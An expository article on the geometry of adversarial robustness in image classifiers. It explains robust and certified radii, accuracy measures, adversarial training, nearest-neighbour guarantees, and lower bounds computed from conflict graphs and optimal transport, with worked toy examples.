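# Why a classifier cannot be equally robust at every point: nearby data of other classes and the trade-off between accuracy and robustness

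## Decision boundaries, robust radius and the accuracy measures

A classifier is a function that gives every input one label from a fixed list, for example "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. They do well on ordinary test images, but a change too small for a person to notice can often flip the label. Researchers try to prevent this by moving the network's decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label changes from one class to another, further from the data. Training that pushes the boundary away from some data points can also bring it closer to others. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured the boundary's movement during training and found both effects at once. It is harder to tell whether this is unavoidable, because the cause can lie in the data, the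 model or the training method.

### An image as a point

A photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the photograph consists of 3,072 numbers and can be treated as a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier assigns a class to every point in this space, although most points look like coloured static to a person. It therefore divides the space into ten regions, one per class, each of which may consist of many separate pieces.

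A path from the cat image in a well-chosen direction eventually crosses the boundary into another region, such as "dog". If the picture still plainly shows a cat just past the boundary, that point is an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to Biggio and colleagues, who searched for such inputs by solving a minimization problem, and Szegedy and colleagues, who found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the name. These changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a classifier can withstand random noise well and still fail against a deliberate search.

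"Small" needs a ruler. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to the $d$ numbers of an image. The two usual measures of its size are

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The first, the ℓ2 norm, is ordinary straight-line distance. The second, the ℓ∞ norm, is the size of the largest single change. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that an attacker may make in the stated norm, and the inputs within that distance of a point form its ball of radius ε. (In the ℓ∞ norm the "ball" is really a cube.)

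Papers usually rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each of the 3,072 numbers up or down by at most eight steps, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Changing every number by the full eight steps gives an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A budget has to be stated with its norm, because an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in fewer pixels. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 steps, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand pixels by 8.

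The common budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger images of ImageNet. These budgets come from the literature and are intended to be small enough that no permitted change alters the true label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because simple detectors catch nearly all the images that the leaderboard's standard attack produces at that size. This is a fair objection about security in practice, but it does not change the geometry. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* points out that budgets are also limited in principle, because with a large enough ε, a real data point of another class can serve as the adversarial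 example.

### Robust radius and certified radius

The robust radius of a correctly classified point is the distance from it to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, assign a radius of zero to any point that the classifier gets wrong. For a classifier $f$ and a point $x$ with true label $y$, this gives

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}\inf\{\|x'-x\| : f(x')\neq f(x)\} & \text{if } f(x)=y,\\ 0 & \text{if } f(x)\neq y.\end{cases}$$

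Xu and colleagues call the same distance the margin and distinguish it from the "logit margin", the correct class's lead over the other classes in the network's output scores. A large logit margin does not guarantee a large distance in the input space.

For a linear classifier with boundary $w\cdot x+b=0$, the robust radius at $x$ is its ℓ2 distance to the boundary, $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_2$. With $w=(3,4)$ and $b=-5$, the point $(3,4)$ has a radius of 20/5 = 4. Deep networks have no such formula, and the exact calculation is computationally hard, so researchers often settle for a certified radius, which is a proven lower bound on the robust radius. If the certified radius is 0.3, no perturbation smaller than 0.3 can change the predicted class, but the robust radius may be much larger.

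Most of the certified radii relevant here come from randomized smoothing or Lipschitz networks. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's answer with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and a more lopsided vote gives a larger radius. A Lipschitz network has a known limit on how fast its scores can change as the input changes, so the radius follows directly from the winning class's lead in score.

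Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate guarantees a stable answer, not necessarily a correct one. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the radius in the theorem from the radius that a program computes with rounded numbers, which may not be a valid bound.

### Three accuracies from five points

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. The table below lists five test points with invented ℓ2 radii. Its third column gives the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation that an attack found.

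| Point | Correct on the clean input? | Smallest change found by attack | Robust radius | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | yes | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | yes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| D | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| E | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clean accuracy is 4/5, or 80%, regardless of the budget. At ε = 0.25, points A, B and C have a large enough robust radius, so robust accuracy is 60%. Only A and B have a large enough certified radius, so certified accuracy is 40%. At ε = 0.5, robust accuracy falls to 40% (A and B) and certified accuracy to 20% (A alone).

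For a real network, the robust radius is usually unknown, so an evaluator has to estimate robust accuracy from the attack and certificate columns. At ε = 0.5 the attack succeeds on D and fails on A, B and C. Counting those three as robust gives 60%, which is too high because the attack missed a successful change to C of size 0.40. Attacks can overestimate robust accuracy in this way, but they can't underestimate it, because a successful attack proves that a point is vulnerable. Certificates can only underestimate it, as with B, which is robust at 0.5 but has a proof that reaches only to 0.40. Together, the two columns show that robust accuracy at 0.5 is between 20% and 60%.

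A weak search for adversarial examples can make a network look more robust than it is. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tests one CIFAR-10 network against several attacks, each with a budget of eight pixel steps. The network's accuracy is 87.3% on clean images and 56.1% against an attack that takes a single step in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. It lowers the accuracy to 50.0% with seven steps and to 45.8% with twenty.

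Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and for all but one the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. RobustBench also excludes some designs, such as models whose gradients with respect to the input are zero, because these can make an attack fail without making the model more robust.

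Most certification methods that work on larger networks are conservative. They may fail to certify a point even when no harmful change exists, as Cohen and colleagues explain. An exact method avoids this problem. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) encoded a network as a system of linear constraints with on/off variables for its units, then used a solver to either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. For one classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. The network's robust accuracy is therefore exactly 95.62%. But the worst-case running time of such a search grows very quickly with the size of the network, and Brau and colleagues still describe current verification research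 as concentrating on incomplete methods.

### Adversarial training and the Bayes classifier

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that ordinary training brings the boundary closer to training and test images alike, even late in training when the error is already low. Adversarial training, which damps this trend considerably, trains the network on the worst perturbed version of each example that an attack can find within the budget. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

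$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of images $x$ with labels $y$, and $S$ for the set of changes within the budget. The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. The inner maximum is the largest loss that any permitted change to an image can cause, and training seeks the weights that minimize the average of these worst losses over the data. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed copies. PGD may miss the worst change, so training reduces a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

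The formula gives every point the same budget, however close it lies to another class. Its outer part is an average, so training can raise the loss on one image if the losses on others fall by more in total. Network size also matters. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse into predicting the same class for every input. The same networks could learn an accurate classifier from unmodified images, so the failure came from their limited capacity.

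The data also limits robustness. The separation of a data set is the smallest distance between two of its points with different classes. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites work in which robustness improves as separation between classes grows. Two points of different classes form a conflicting pair if they lie so close together that no classifier can be correct throughout both of their balls of radius ε. A pair that does not conflict at a budget of ε = 4/255 may conflict at 8/255.

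Classes can also overlap, so that the same input sometimes belongs to one class and sometimes to another. A classifier then maximizes its accuracy on clean inputs by picking the more probable class for each one. If inputs of a certain kind are cats 70% of the time and dogs 30% of the time, it should answer "cat" and be wrong 30% of the time. The classifier that does this everywhere is the Bayes classifier, and it has the highest clean accuracy possible for the data distribution. Its definition does not involve distance, so its boundary may be very close to many points.

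### Sacrificed points

In the five-point example, retraining could raise C's robust radius from 0.40 to 0.60 by moving the boundary past D, which would then get the wrong label. Clean accuracy would drop from 80% to 60%, while robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 would rise from 40% to 60%. If the boundary instead moved towards B, so that B and C both ended with a radius of 0.55, robust accuracy at 0.5 would also rise to 60%, and clean accuracy would stay at 80%. Neither accuracy measure would reflect that B's radius had shrunk by 0.15.

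D in the first case and B in the second are sacrificed points, which lose robust radius or their correct label so that other points can gain. "Sacrificed point" (or "sacrificial point") is a working label, not an established term, and similar terms in the literature mean different things. Xu and colleagues call a point "vulnerable" when its margin is small at a given moment, which doesn't imply a trade-off with any other point. A "hard" example is usually one that is difficult for a model to fit. "Pruned" applies to training points that a method removes before learning, and *It Is All About Data* describes selection methods of this kind, which increase the separation among the remaining points. Removing a training point can amount to a sacrifice if the final classifier then gets that point wrong, but the classifier may still label it correctly because of its neighbours.

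## Three points in a plane: when one point's gain is another's loss

In the five-point example, increasing C's robust radius reduced B's. Whether this trade-off is unavoidable depends on where the points lie and how much room the current boundary leaves unused. Examples with two or three points are enough to show both effects.

The question of whether a classifier can be robust at every point only makes sense for data points. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, note that only a constant classifier, which assigns the same class everywhere, can keep its robustness radius above a fixed positive minimum at every input. Any other classifier has a decision boundary, and inputs next to it have a radius close to zero.

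### The limit on the sum of two radii

Let $a$ and $b$ be points of different classes, and suppose that a classifier labels both correctly. Their robust radii then satisfy

$$R(a)+R(b)\le\|a-b\|.$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which says that a route from $a$ to $b$ through a third point $z$ is never shorter than the direct one:

$$\|a-b\|\le\|a-z\|+\|z-b\|.$$

The two sides are equal when $z$ lies on the segment between $a$ and $b$. If the radii added up to more than $\|a-b\|$, this segment would contain a point $z$ less than $R(a)$ from $a$ and less than $R(b)$ from $b$. Every input within $R(a)$ of $a$ has $a$'s label, and every input within $R(b)$ of $b$ has $b$'s label, so $z$ would have both. But a classifier gives each input only one label, so the radii can't add up to more than $\|a-b\|$.

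This holds for any classifier, in any norm and any number of dimensions. The triangle inequality also shows that a classifier can reach the limit. If two radii add up to exactly $\|a-b\|$, the interiors of the two balls do not overlap, because a path from $a$ to $b$ through a shared point would be shorter than the direct one. A classifier can therefore label both interiors correctly, however it divides the distance between $a$ and $b$.

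Suppose $a$ is at 0 and $b$ is at 1 on a line, with the boundary at 0.5. Both radii are 0.5. Moving the boundary to 0.7 changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, so $b$ loses exactly what $a$ gains. Clean accuracy stays at 100%, but robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 drops from 100% to 50%. If the boundary moves on to 1.2, $a$ has a radius of 1.2, which is more than the distance between the points. The limit on the radii no longer applies, because the classifier now gives $b$ the wrong label.

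A certified radius is at most the robust radius, so the certified radii of $a$ and $b$ also add up to at most 1. If a program outputs 0.6 for one and 0.5 for the other, at least one of them is wrong. A better proof method can bring the certified radius closer to the robust radius, but the robust radii still add up to at most 1.

Suppose that the true class changes at 0.5 but the classifier's answer changes only at 0.7. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) calls such a stretch a region of over-robustness for $a$'s class and a region of adversarial examples for $b$'s class. The usual definition of robustness counts the whole stretch as robustness at $a$, because it requires only that the classifier's answer stay the same. The paper's refined definition excludes the part of the ball where the true class has changed.

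### Gains that cost nothing

A gain for one point does not always mean a loss for another. For example, the same two points could lie in a plane at (0, 0) and (1, 0), with the wave $y=0.1\cos(\pi x)$ as the boundary. The left point lies below the curve and the right point above it, so a classifier that separates the classes along the curve gets both right. But the curve passes within 0.1 of each point, so each has a radius of only 0.1.

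Replacing the wave with the vertical line $x=0.5$ raises both radii to 0.5. The two radii had added up to only 0.2 out of a possible 1, so even changing them to 0.9 and 0.1 would not have reduced the right point's radius. Raising one radius requires lowering the other only once their sum has reached the distance between the points.

### Half the distance for every training point

The nearest-neighbour rule is a very simple classifier that gives each input the label of the closest training point. Let $s(x)$ be the distance from a training point $x$ to the nearest training point of another class. The robust radius of $x$ is then at least $s(x)/2$, so for the closest pairs of points from different classes, the two radii add up to the full distance between the points.

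To see why, move from $x$ to an input $z$ less than $s(x)/2$ away, and let $x'$ be any training point of another class. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|z-x'\|\ge\|x-x'\|-\|z-x\|>s(x)-\tfrac{1}{2}s(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}s(x)>\|z-x\|.$$

So $z$ is closer to $x$ than to any point of another class, and it keeps $x$'s label.

*On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) proves a version that also covers test points. If a test point is more than δ closer to the nearest training point of the correct class than to the nearest one of another class, its radius is at least δ/2. With distances of 0.3 and 0.9, for example, the guaranteed radius is about 0.3. A training point is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so the half-distance guarantee is a special case of this result.

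The guarantee is strong for training points and much weaker for new ones. Hagai and Weiss prove that every test point is guaranteed a radius of half the distance between the classes only as the number of training examples goes to infinity. The guarantee also depends on the norm. If the rule measures closeness in ℓ2, guaranteeing an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 distance of about 3.48 between the classes. This is twice the ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 to every pixel value, which is 1.74.

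Still, adversarial training can put the boundary closer to some points than the data requires. Hagai and Weiss trained a network on two-dimensional data with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes both wrong labels on the original points and changes in the network's answer near them. The network's boundary cut through the balls around some of the training points. The nearest-neighbour boundary did not cut through those balls, so a classifier could have been robust at all of those points.

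Hagai and Weiss also compared the two methods on 135 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The nearest-neighbour rule had the higher average robust accuracy over a range of attacks. It also beat almost all of 69 models from RobustBench against perturbations that they call only slightly different from those in training. This understates the difference in one of their examples, where a network trained for 8/255 in ℓ∞ is tested with an ℓ2 budget of √d × 8/255. On CIFAR-10 this budget is the same 1.74, more than three times RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. It also permits large changes to a few pixels, which were absent from the network's training.

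### When the exchange is exact

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are each other's nearest point of another class, at distance $D$. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each a radius of at least $D/2$, and the two radii can't add up to more than $D$, so both are exactly $D/2$. If another classifier labels both points correctly and increases the radius at $a$ by 0.1, the radius at $b$ must be at least 0.1 smaller.

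A point that is not paired in this way can still gain robustness without any other point losing it. Suppose there is a minus point at (0, 0) and plus points at (1, 0) and (0, 3). The minus point and the plus point at (1, 0) are each other's nearest, so the nearest-neighbour rule gives both a radius of 0.5. The far plus point gets 1.5, half its distance to the minus point. If we shrink the minus region to a disc of radius 0.5 around the minus point and label everything else plus, the two close points keep their radius of 0.5, and the far point's radius rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The minus point's radius depends only on the closest part of the boundary, so moving the boundary in to a distance of 0.5 in other directions doesn't reduce it.

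Label noise can also make the nearest-neighbour rule less robust. Wang and colleagues studied the version that takes a majority vote among the $k$ nearest training points. If $k$ stays fixed while the training set grows, the robustness radius shrinks to zero wherever both labels are possible, under mild conditions on the distribution. This happens because, with enough data, any small neighbourhood of such an input contains a spot whose $k$ nearest neighbours all have one label and another whose $k$ nearest neighbours all have the other. Accuracy can still be high. If the Bayes classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the rule with $k=1$ is right 82% of the time in the limit.

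A larger vote averages out the noise. Wang and colleagues prove that the rule's robustness approaches the Bayes classifier's if $k$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of training points and $d$ the number of dimensions. They consider this too large for practical use. For 50,000 images the size of CIFAR-10's, this is about 41,000 before any constants, so most of the training set would vote on every image.

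Their practical alternative keeps $k=1$ but removes some training points. The algorithm first marks a point to keep if a confident vote among many of its neighbours matches both its label and the votes at all training points within a distance $r$. It then removes the fewest unmarked points needed to ensure that no two points of different classes lie within $r$ of each other. On Halfmoon, a synthetic data set in the plane, and Abalone, where the task is to tell the age of shellfish, this method did better than the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule and two adversarially trained versions at every attack size tested. On MNIST, where the task was to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, it was slightly less accurate against small perturbations but more accurate against large ones.

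### Three points and a straight line

The choice of model can also make one point's gain another's loss. Suppose the plus points are at (−1, 0.2) and (1, 0.2), the minus point is at (0, −0.2), and the classifier can use only straight boundaries. The line $y=0$ gives all three points a radius of 0.2. Raising it to $y=0.1$ increases the minus point's radius to 0.3 but reduces each plus point's radius to 0.1, which looks like the exchange on the line from 0 to 1.

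No straight line can guarantee all three points a radius of more than 0.2. Suppose a line separates the two classes and every point is at least $r$ from it. The midpoint of the two plus points, (0, 0.2), is then also at least $r$ from the line, on the plus side. This midpoint is 0.4 from the minus point. The radii of two points on opposite sides of the line can't add up to more than the distance between them, so $2r\le0.4$.

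A bent boundary avoids this problem. Each plus point is $\sqrt{1^2+0.4^2}\approx1.08$ from the minus point, so the nearest-neighbour rule gives all three points a radius of about 0.54. Its boundary is shaped like a tent, with its peak at (0, 1.25), sides running down through (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), and the minus region inside. Each radius is more than two and a half times what the best straight line guarantees, and by the limit on two radii, no boundary can give all three points a larger one.

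| Boundary | Radius of each plus point | Radius of the minus point | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line $y=0$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100% | 0% |
| Line $y=0.1$ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 100% | 0% |
| None (everything is plus) | unlimited | 0 (wrong label) | 67% | 67% |
| Tent | 0.54 | 0.54 | 100% | 100% |

These three points force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness only if the boundary must be a straight line. A straight line that classifies all three correctly can give at most one of them a radius of 0.5, which limits robust accuracy at that budget to 33%. Misclassifying the minus point raises robust accuracy to 67% but lowers clean accuracy to 67%. The trade-off disappears if the boundary can bend. The small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD may have been similarly limited when they collapsed into giving every input the same answer.

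The tent needs very little extra capacity. A ReLU network, whose hidden units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can represent it with four hidden units. In general, robustness can require many more parameters. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies how many parameters such a network needs to label every training point correctly throughout a ball around it. The ball's radius is a fraction ρ of half the separation. A large enough network can achieve any ρ below 1. No network can achieve a ρ above 1, because the balls around the closest pair overlap and would need different labels in the same place.

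Kim and colleagues prove that robustness requires no extra parameters, apart from logarithmic factors, for ρ up to $1/(5N\sqrt d)$, where $N$ is the number of training points. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this limit is about 0.00000007, which is too small to be of much practical use. At larger radii, they prove that some data sets need at least $\rho^2\min(N-1,d)$ units in the network's first hidden layer. For images of CIFAR-10's size, this is 768 units at ρ = 0.5 and about 2,490 at ρ = 0.9. These are worst cases, and an actual image collection may need fewer, but they show that a network can be too small to be robust at a radius that the data allows.

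### Why one radius for every point wastes robustness

Standard adversarial training and the usual benchmarks apply the same perturbation radius to every point. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) illustrates the problem with three points. A and B have different classes and lie close together, while C lies far from the other class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B are 0.4 apart and C is 4 from the nearest point of the other class. No classifier can assign each point's class to the whole ball of radius 1 around it, because the balls around A and B overlap. A radius of 0.2 works for A and B, but it is only a tenth of the radius of 2 that the half-distance guarantee would give C.

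Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give an example in which a fixed radius fails even though no points conflict. Points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) belong to class 0, and points (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) to class 1. The horizontal line at height 1 labels all four correctly with a radius of at least 0.1, so it has perfect robust accuracy at ε = 0.1. Yet it passes only 0.1 from (1, 0.9), whose nearest point of the other class is 1.1 away. (The paper's text gives the neglected point as (1, −0.1), which is not one of the four.)

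The nearest-neighbour rule puts the decision boundary 0.1 from each left point and 0.55 from each right point. Both this rule and the horizontal line score perfectly at ε = 0.1, so an evaluation at that budget does not show a difference between them. At ε = 0.5, the line is robust at one of the four points and the nearest-neighbour rule at two. Tilting the line does not help, because only a horizontal line stays 0.1 from both left points.

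However, the radius at (1, 2) falls from 1.0 with the line to 0.55, so (1, 2) loses exactly the 0.45 that (1, 0.9) gains. Chowdhury and Urner prefer the more even split because they want a classifier to be as robust as possible everywhere. A fixed budget of 0.1 gives no reason to prefer either one.

A fixed radius that is too large does more damage. Chowdhury and Urner describe a distribution with two equally likely inputs of different classes, less than $r$ apart. The Bayes classifier gets both right but has a robust accuracy of zero at radius $r$. A constant classifier gets one wrong but has a robust accuracy of 50%, the highest possible here. For larger data sets, finding how many points a classifier must fail to classify robustly at a fixed radius is a counting problem.

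They also bound the loss of clean accuracy. If at most 2% of the data lies within $r$ of a Bayes classifier's boundary, the classifier with the best robust accuracy at $r$ has a clean accuracy at most two percentage points below the Bayes classifier's. But this guarantee can fail at a slightly larger radius. Chowdhury and Urner construct well-separated distributions for which the classifier with the best robust accuracy at the larger radius disagrees with the Bayes classifier on half of the inputs.

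Chowdhury and Urner's remedy is to give each training point its own ball of radius $c\cdot s(x)$, where $c$ is a constant of at most 1/2. Balls of different classes then never overlap, because each covers at most half the distance between their centres. Random points from each ball, labelled like its centre, become extra training data. They prove that the nearest-neighbour rule still approaches perfect accuracy on this enlarged data if every input has only one possible label. The number of examples their bound requires grows exponentially with the dimension, so the theorem has little bearing on photographs. The title of the published version, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022), states their conclusion.

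### Regions that vary by point

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri go further and replace the ball around each input $x$ that can occur in the data with a region $V_x$, which contains all inputs closer to $x$ than to any input for which the other class is at least as likely. For the points at 0 and 1, the region of 0 is everything to the left of 0.5. The largest ball around $x$ inside $V_x$ has a radius of half the distance to the other class, as with the nearest-neighbour rule. Where both classes are equally likely, the region is the single point $x$.

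The classifier that fits these regions agrees with the Bayes classifier on every input that can occur. It gives any other input the label of the nearest class region in the data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that this classifier keeps the Bayes classifier's full accuracy under every change within $V_x$. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions around all points at once, though one may have larger regions around some.

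This removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness by requiring less robustness where the classes are close. A and B in the three-point example still get only 0.2 each. If the classes touch, the regions near where they meet shrink towards zero, and an attacker with a fixed budget will still succeed there.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a learning method neighbourhood consistent if it approaches this ideal with enough data, whatever the distribution. Finite data can't determine the exact edge of $V_x$, so they test smaller regions $V_x^\kappa$, which contain the inputs whose distance to $x$ is less than κ times their distance to the other class. With κ = 0.5, the region of the point at 0 runs from −1 to 1/3. For every κ below 1, the share of examples that the method labels correctly throughout these regions must come arbitrarily close to the Bayes classifier's accuracy, with probability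 arbitrarily close to 1.

For nearest neighbours, this requires the number of votes to grow faster than $\log n$ but more slowly than $n$:

$$\frac{k_n}{n}\to0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\log n}{k_n}\to0.$$

A vote of $\sqrt n$ neighbours meets this condition, or 1,000 neighbours for a million training points. Ordinary consistency, which concerns clean accuracy alone, requires only that $k_n$ grow without limit and more slowly than $n$. The extra votes are necessary because the classifier must be right throughout a region, not just at a typical point. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that $k_n$ of order $\log n$ fails when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the probability of the positive class at $x$ is $x$.

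Kernel classifiers, which give closer training points more weight in the vote, also qualify if that weight falls faster than any power of the distance and the kernel's width shrinks slowly enough as data accumulates. Histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and take a vote in each, do not qualify, because an attacker can push an input into a cell that never contains data, where the classifier has no basis for choosing a label.

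Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri ran a small experiment on synthetic circles, and the results agreed with the theory. They flipped 20% of the labels at random, so no classifier could exceed 80% accuracy. An exponential kernel approached 80% at κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, though more slowly for the larger regions. A polynomial kernel, whose weights fall too slowly, had good clean accuracy but did worse as the regions grew. Each measurement averaged three trials of only 20 test points. The researchers could approximate $V_x$ because they had designed the distribution themselves. Nobody can compute these regions for photographs, because nobody knows exactly which inputs can occur.

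## The fewest points that must be given up at a fixed radius

At a fixed perturbation budget ε, a classifier is either robust at a data point or not, so we can count the fewest points it must give up because of conflicts between points. This minimum depends only on the distances between points of different classes, and it holds for every classifier, however large or well trained. We can therefore tell whether a given robust accuracy is impossible on this data or a particular network has failed to reach it.

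### The conflict graph

The data can be drawn as a graph in which each point is a node and an edge joins any two points that have different classes and lie at most 2ε apart. Each edge is a conflicting pair, because the balls of radius ε around its two points share the midpoint, which can have only one label.

If no two points in a set are joined by an edge, the balls around points of different classes do not overlap. A classifier that assigns each ball the class of its centre is then robust at every point in the set. The best possible robust accuracy therefore comes from giving up the fewest points whose removal leaves no edges.

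For example, suppose the plus points on a line are at 0, 3 and 4, and the minus points are at 1, 3.5 and 9. The closest points of different classes are 0.5 apart, so at ε = 0.2 the graph has no edges and a classifier can be robust at all six points. At ε = 0.3, edges join points up to 0.6 apart, which connects 3.5 to both 3 and 4. Giving up 3.5 removes both edges. At ε = 0.6, a third edge connects 0 and 1, so the classifier must also give up one of those two points.

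| ε | Conflicting pairs | Points given up | Best robust accuracy | Highest clean accuracy at that robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | none | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| 0.3 | 3 and 3.5; 4 and 3.5 | 3.5 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| 0.6 | 3 and 3.5; 4 and 3.5; 0 and 1 | 3.5, and either 0 or 1 | 4/6 | 5/6 |

### Losing radius and losing the label

The last column shows that a point that is given up can still be classified correctly. At ε = 0.3, a classifier can assign "minus" between 3.3 and 3.7 and "plus" just outside this interval. The point at 3.5 is then still correct, with a radius of 0.2, and the points at 3 and 4 have the required radius of 0.3.

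At ε = 0.6, the ball around 3 runs from 2.4 to 3.6 and contains 3.5. A classifier that is robust at 3 must therefore answer "plus" at 3.5, which is wrong. Giving up 3.5 in this way allows the classifier to be robust at two other points. The conflict between 0 and 1 is milder because both points can still be labeled correctly. With the boundary just below 0.4, the point at 1 has the required radius and the point at 0 has a radius of about 0.4.

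A sacrificed point must be misclassified only if it lies within ε of a kept point of another class. Otherwise it can still be classified correctly, but with a robust radius smaller than ε. This assumes that no input appears in the data with two different labels. Two points of different classes at distance $D$ start to conflict at ε = $D/2$, but neither has to be misclassified until ε reaches $D$.

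This also determines whether clean accuracy has to fall. It doesn't at ε = 0.3, but at ε = 0.6 a classifier that labels all six points correctly can be robust at only two of them. The points at 3, 3.5 and 4 can't have radii above 0.5, and only one of 0 and 1 can have a radius of 0.6, so the two robust points are that one and the point at 9. Mislabelling 3.5 raises the best robust accuracy from 2/6 to 4/6.

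### Why the largest matching gives the answer

Larger data sets require a systematic method. A matching is a set of edges that share no endpoints. A classifier must give up at least one endpoint of every edge, so it must give up at least as many points as there are edges in any matching. At ε = 0.6, the edges from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 3.5 form a matching of size two, so the classifier must give up at least two points.

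König's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, states that this limit is exact when every edge runs between two groups of nodes, here the plus and minus points. The fewest points to give up equals the size of the largest matching. The proof also shows which points to choose:

1. Find a largest matching and start from every plus point that it leaves out. In the example, this is the point at 4.
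2. From a plus point, follow any edge to a minus point. From a minus point, follow its matching edge back to a plus point. Starting at 4, this leads to 3.5 and then to 3.
3. Give up every minus point reached and every plus point not reached. These are 3.5 and 0.

Every edge contains a sacrificed point, because an edge from a reached plus point always leads to a reached minus point. There are also no more sacrificed points than edges in the matching. Every unreached plus point is matched, because the search starts from all the unmatched ones. Every reached minus point is matched too, because otherwise swapping the matched and unmatched edges along the path to it would give a larger matching. No matching edge contains two sacrificed points, because if the search reaches the edge's minus end, it reaches the plus end in the next step.

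Computers can find a largest matching efficiently even with thousands of points, whereas checking every possible set of sacrificed points would be hopeless.

### The same bound as a transport cost

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) extended the count from finite sets of points to probability distributions. Optimal transport is the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Here, the most efficient way to move one class's distribution onto the other's is the one that moves the least probability between points the attacker cannot turn into the same input. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gave a simpler proof for attacks limited by distance.

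Suppose that the two classes are equally likely, with distributions $p$ and $q$. The lowest possible error under attack, which is one minus the best robust accuracy, is then

$$R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12\bigl(1-D_\varepsilon(p,q)\bigr),\qquad D_\varepsilon(p,q)=\inf_\pi\ \Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\bigl[\|x-x'\|>2\varepsilon\bigr].$$

A plan π pairs all the probability of one class with that of the other, and $D_\varepsilon$ is the share paired more than 2ε apart under the best plan. In the example, each point has a third of its class's probability. At ε = 0.6, the best plan pairs 0 with 1, 3 with 3.5, and 4 with 9. Only the last pair is more than 2ε = 1.2 apart, so $D_\varepsilon$ and the lowest error are both 1/3, and the error amounts to two points in six.

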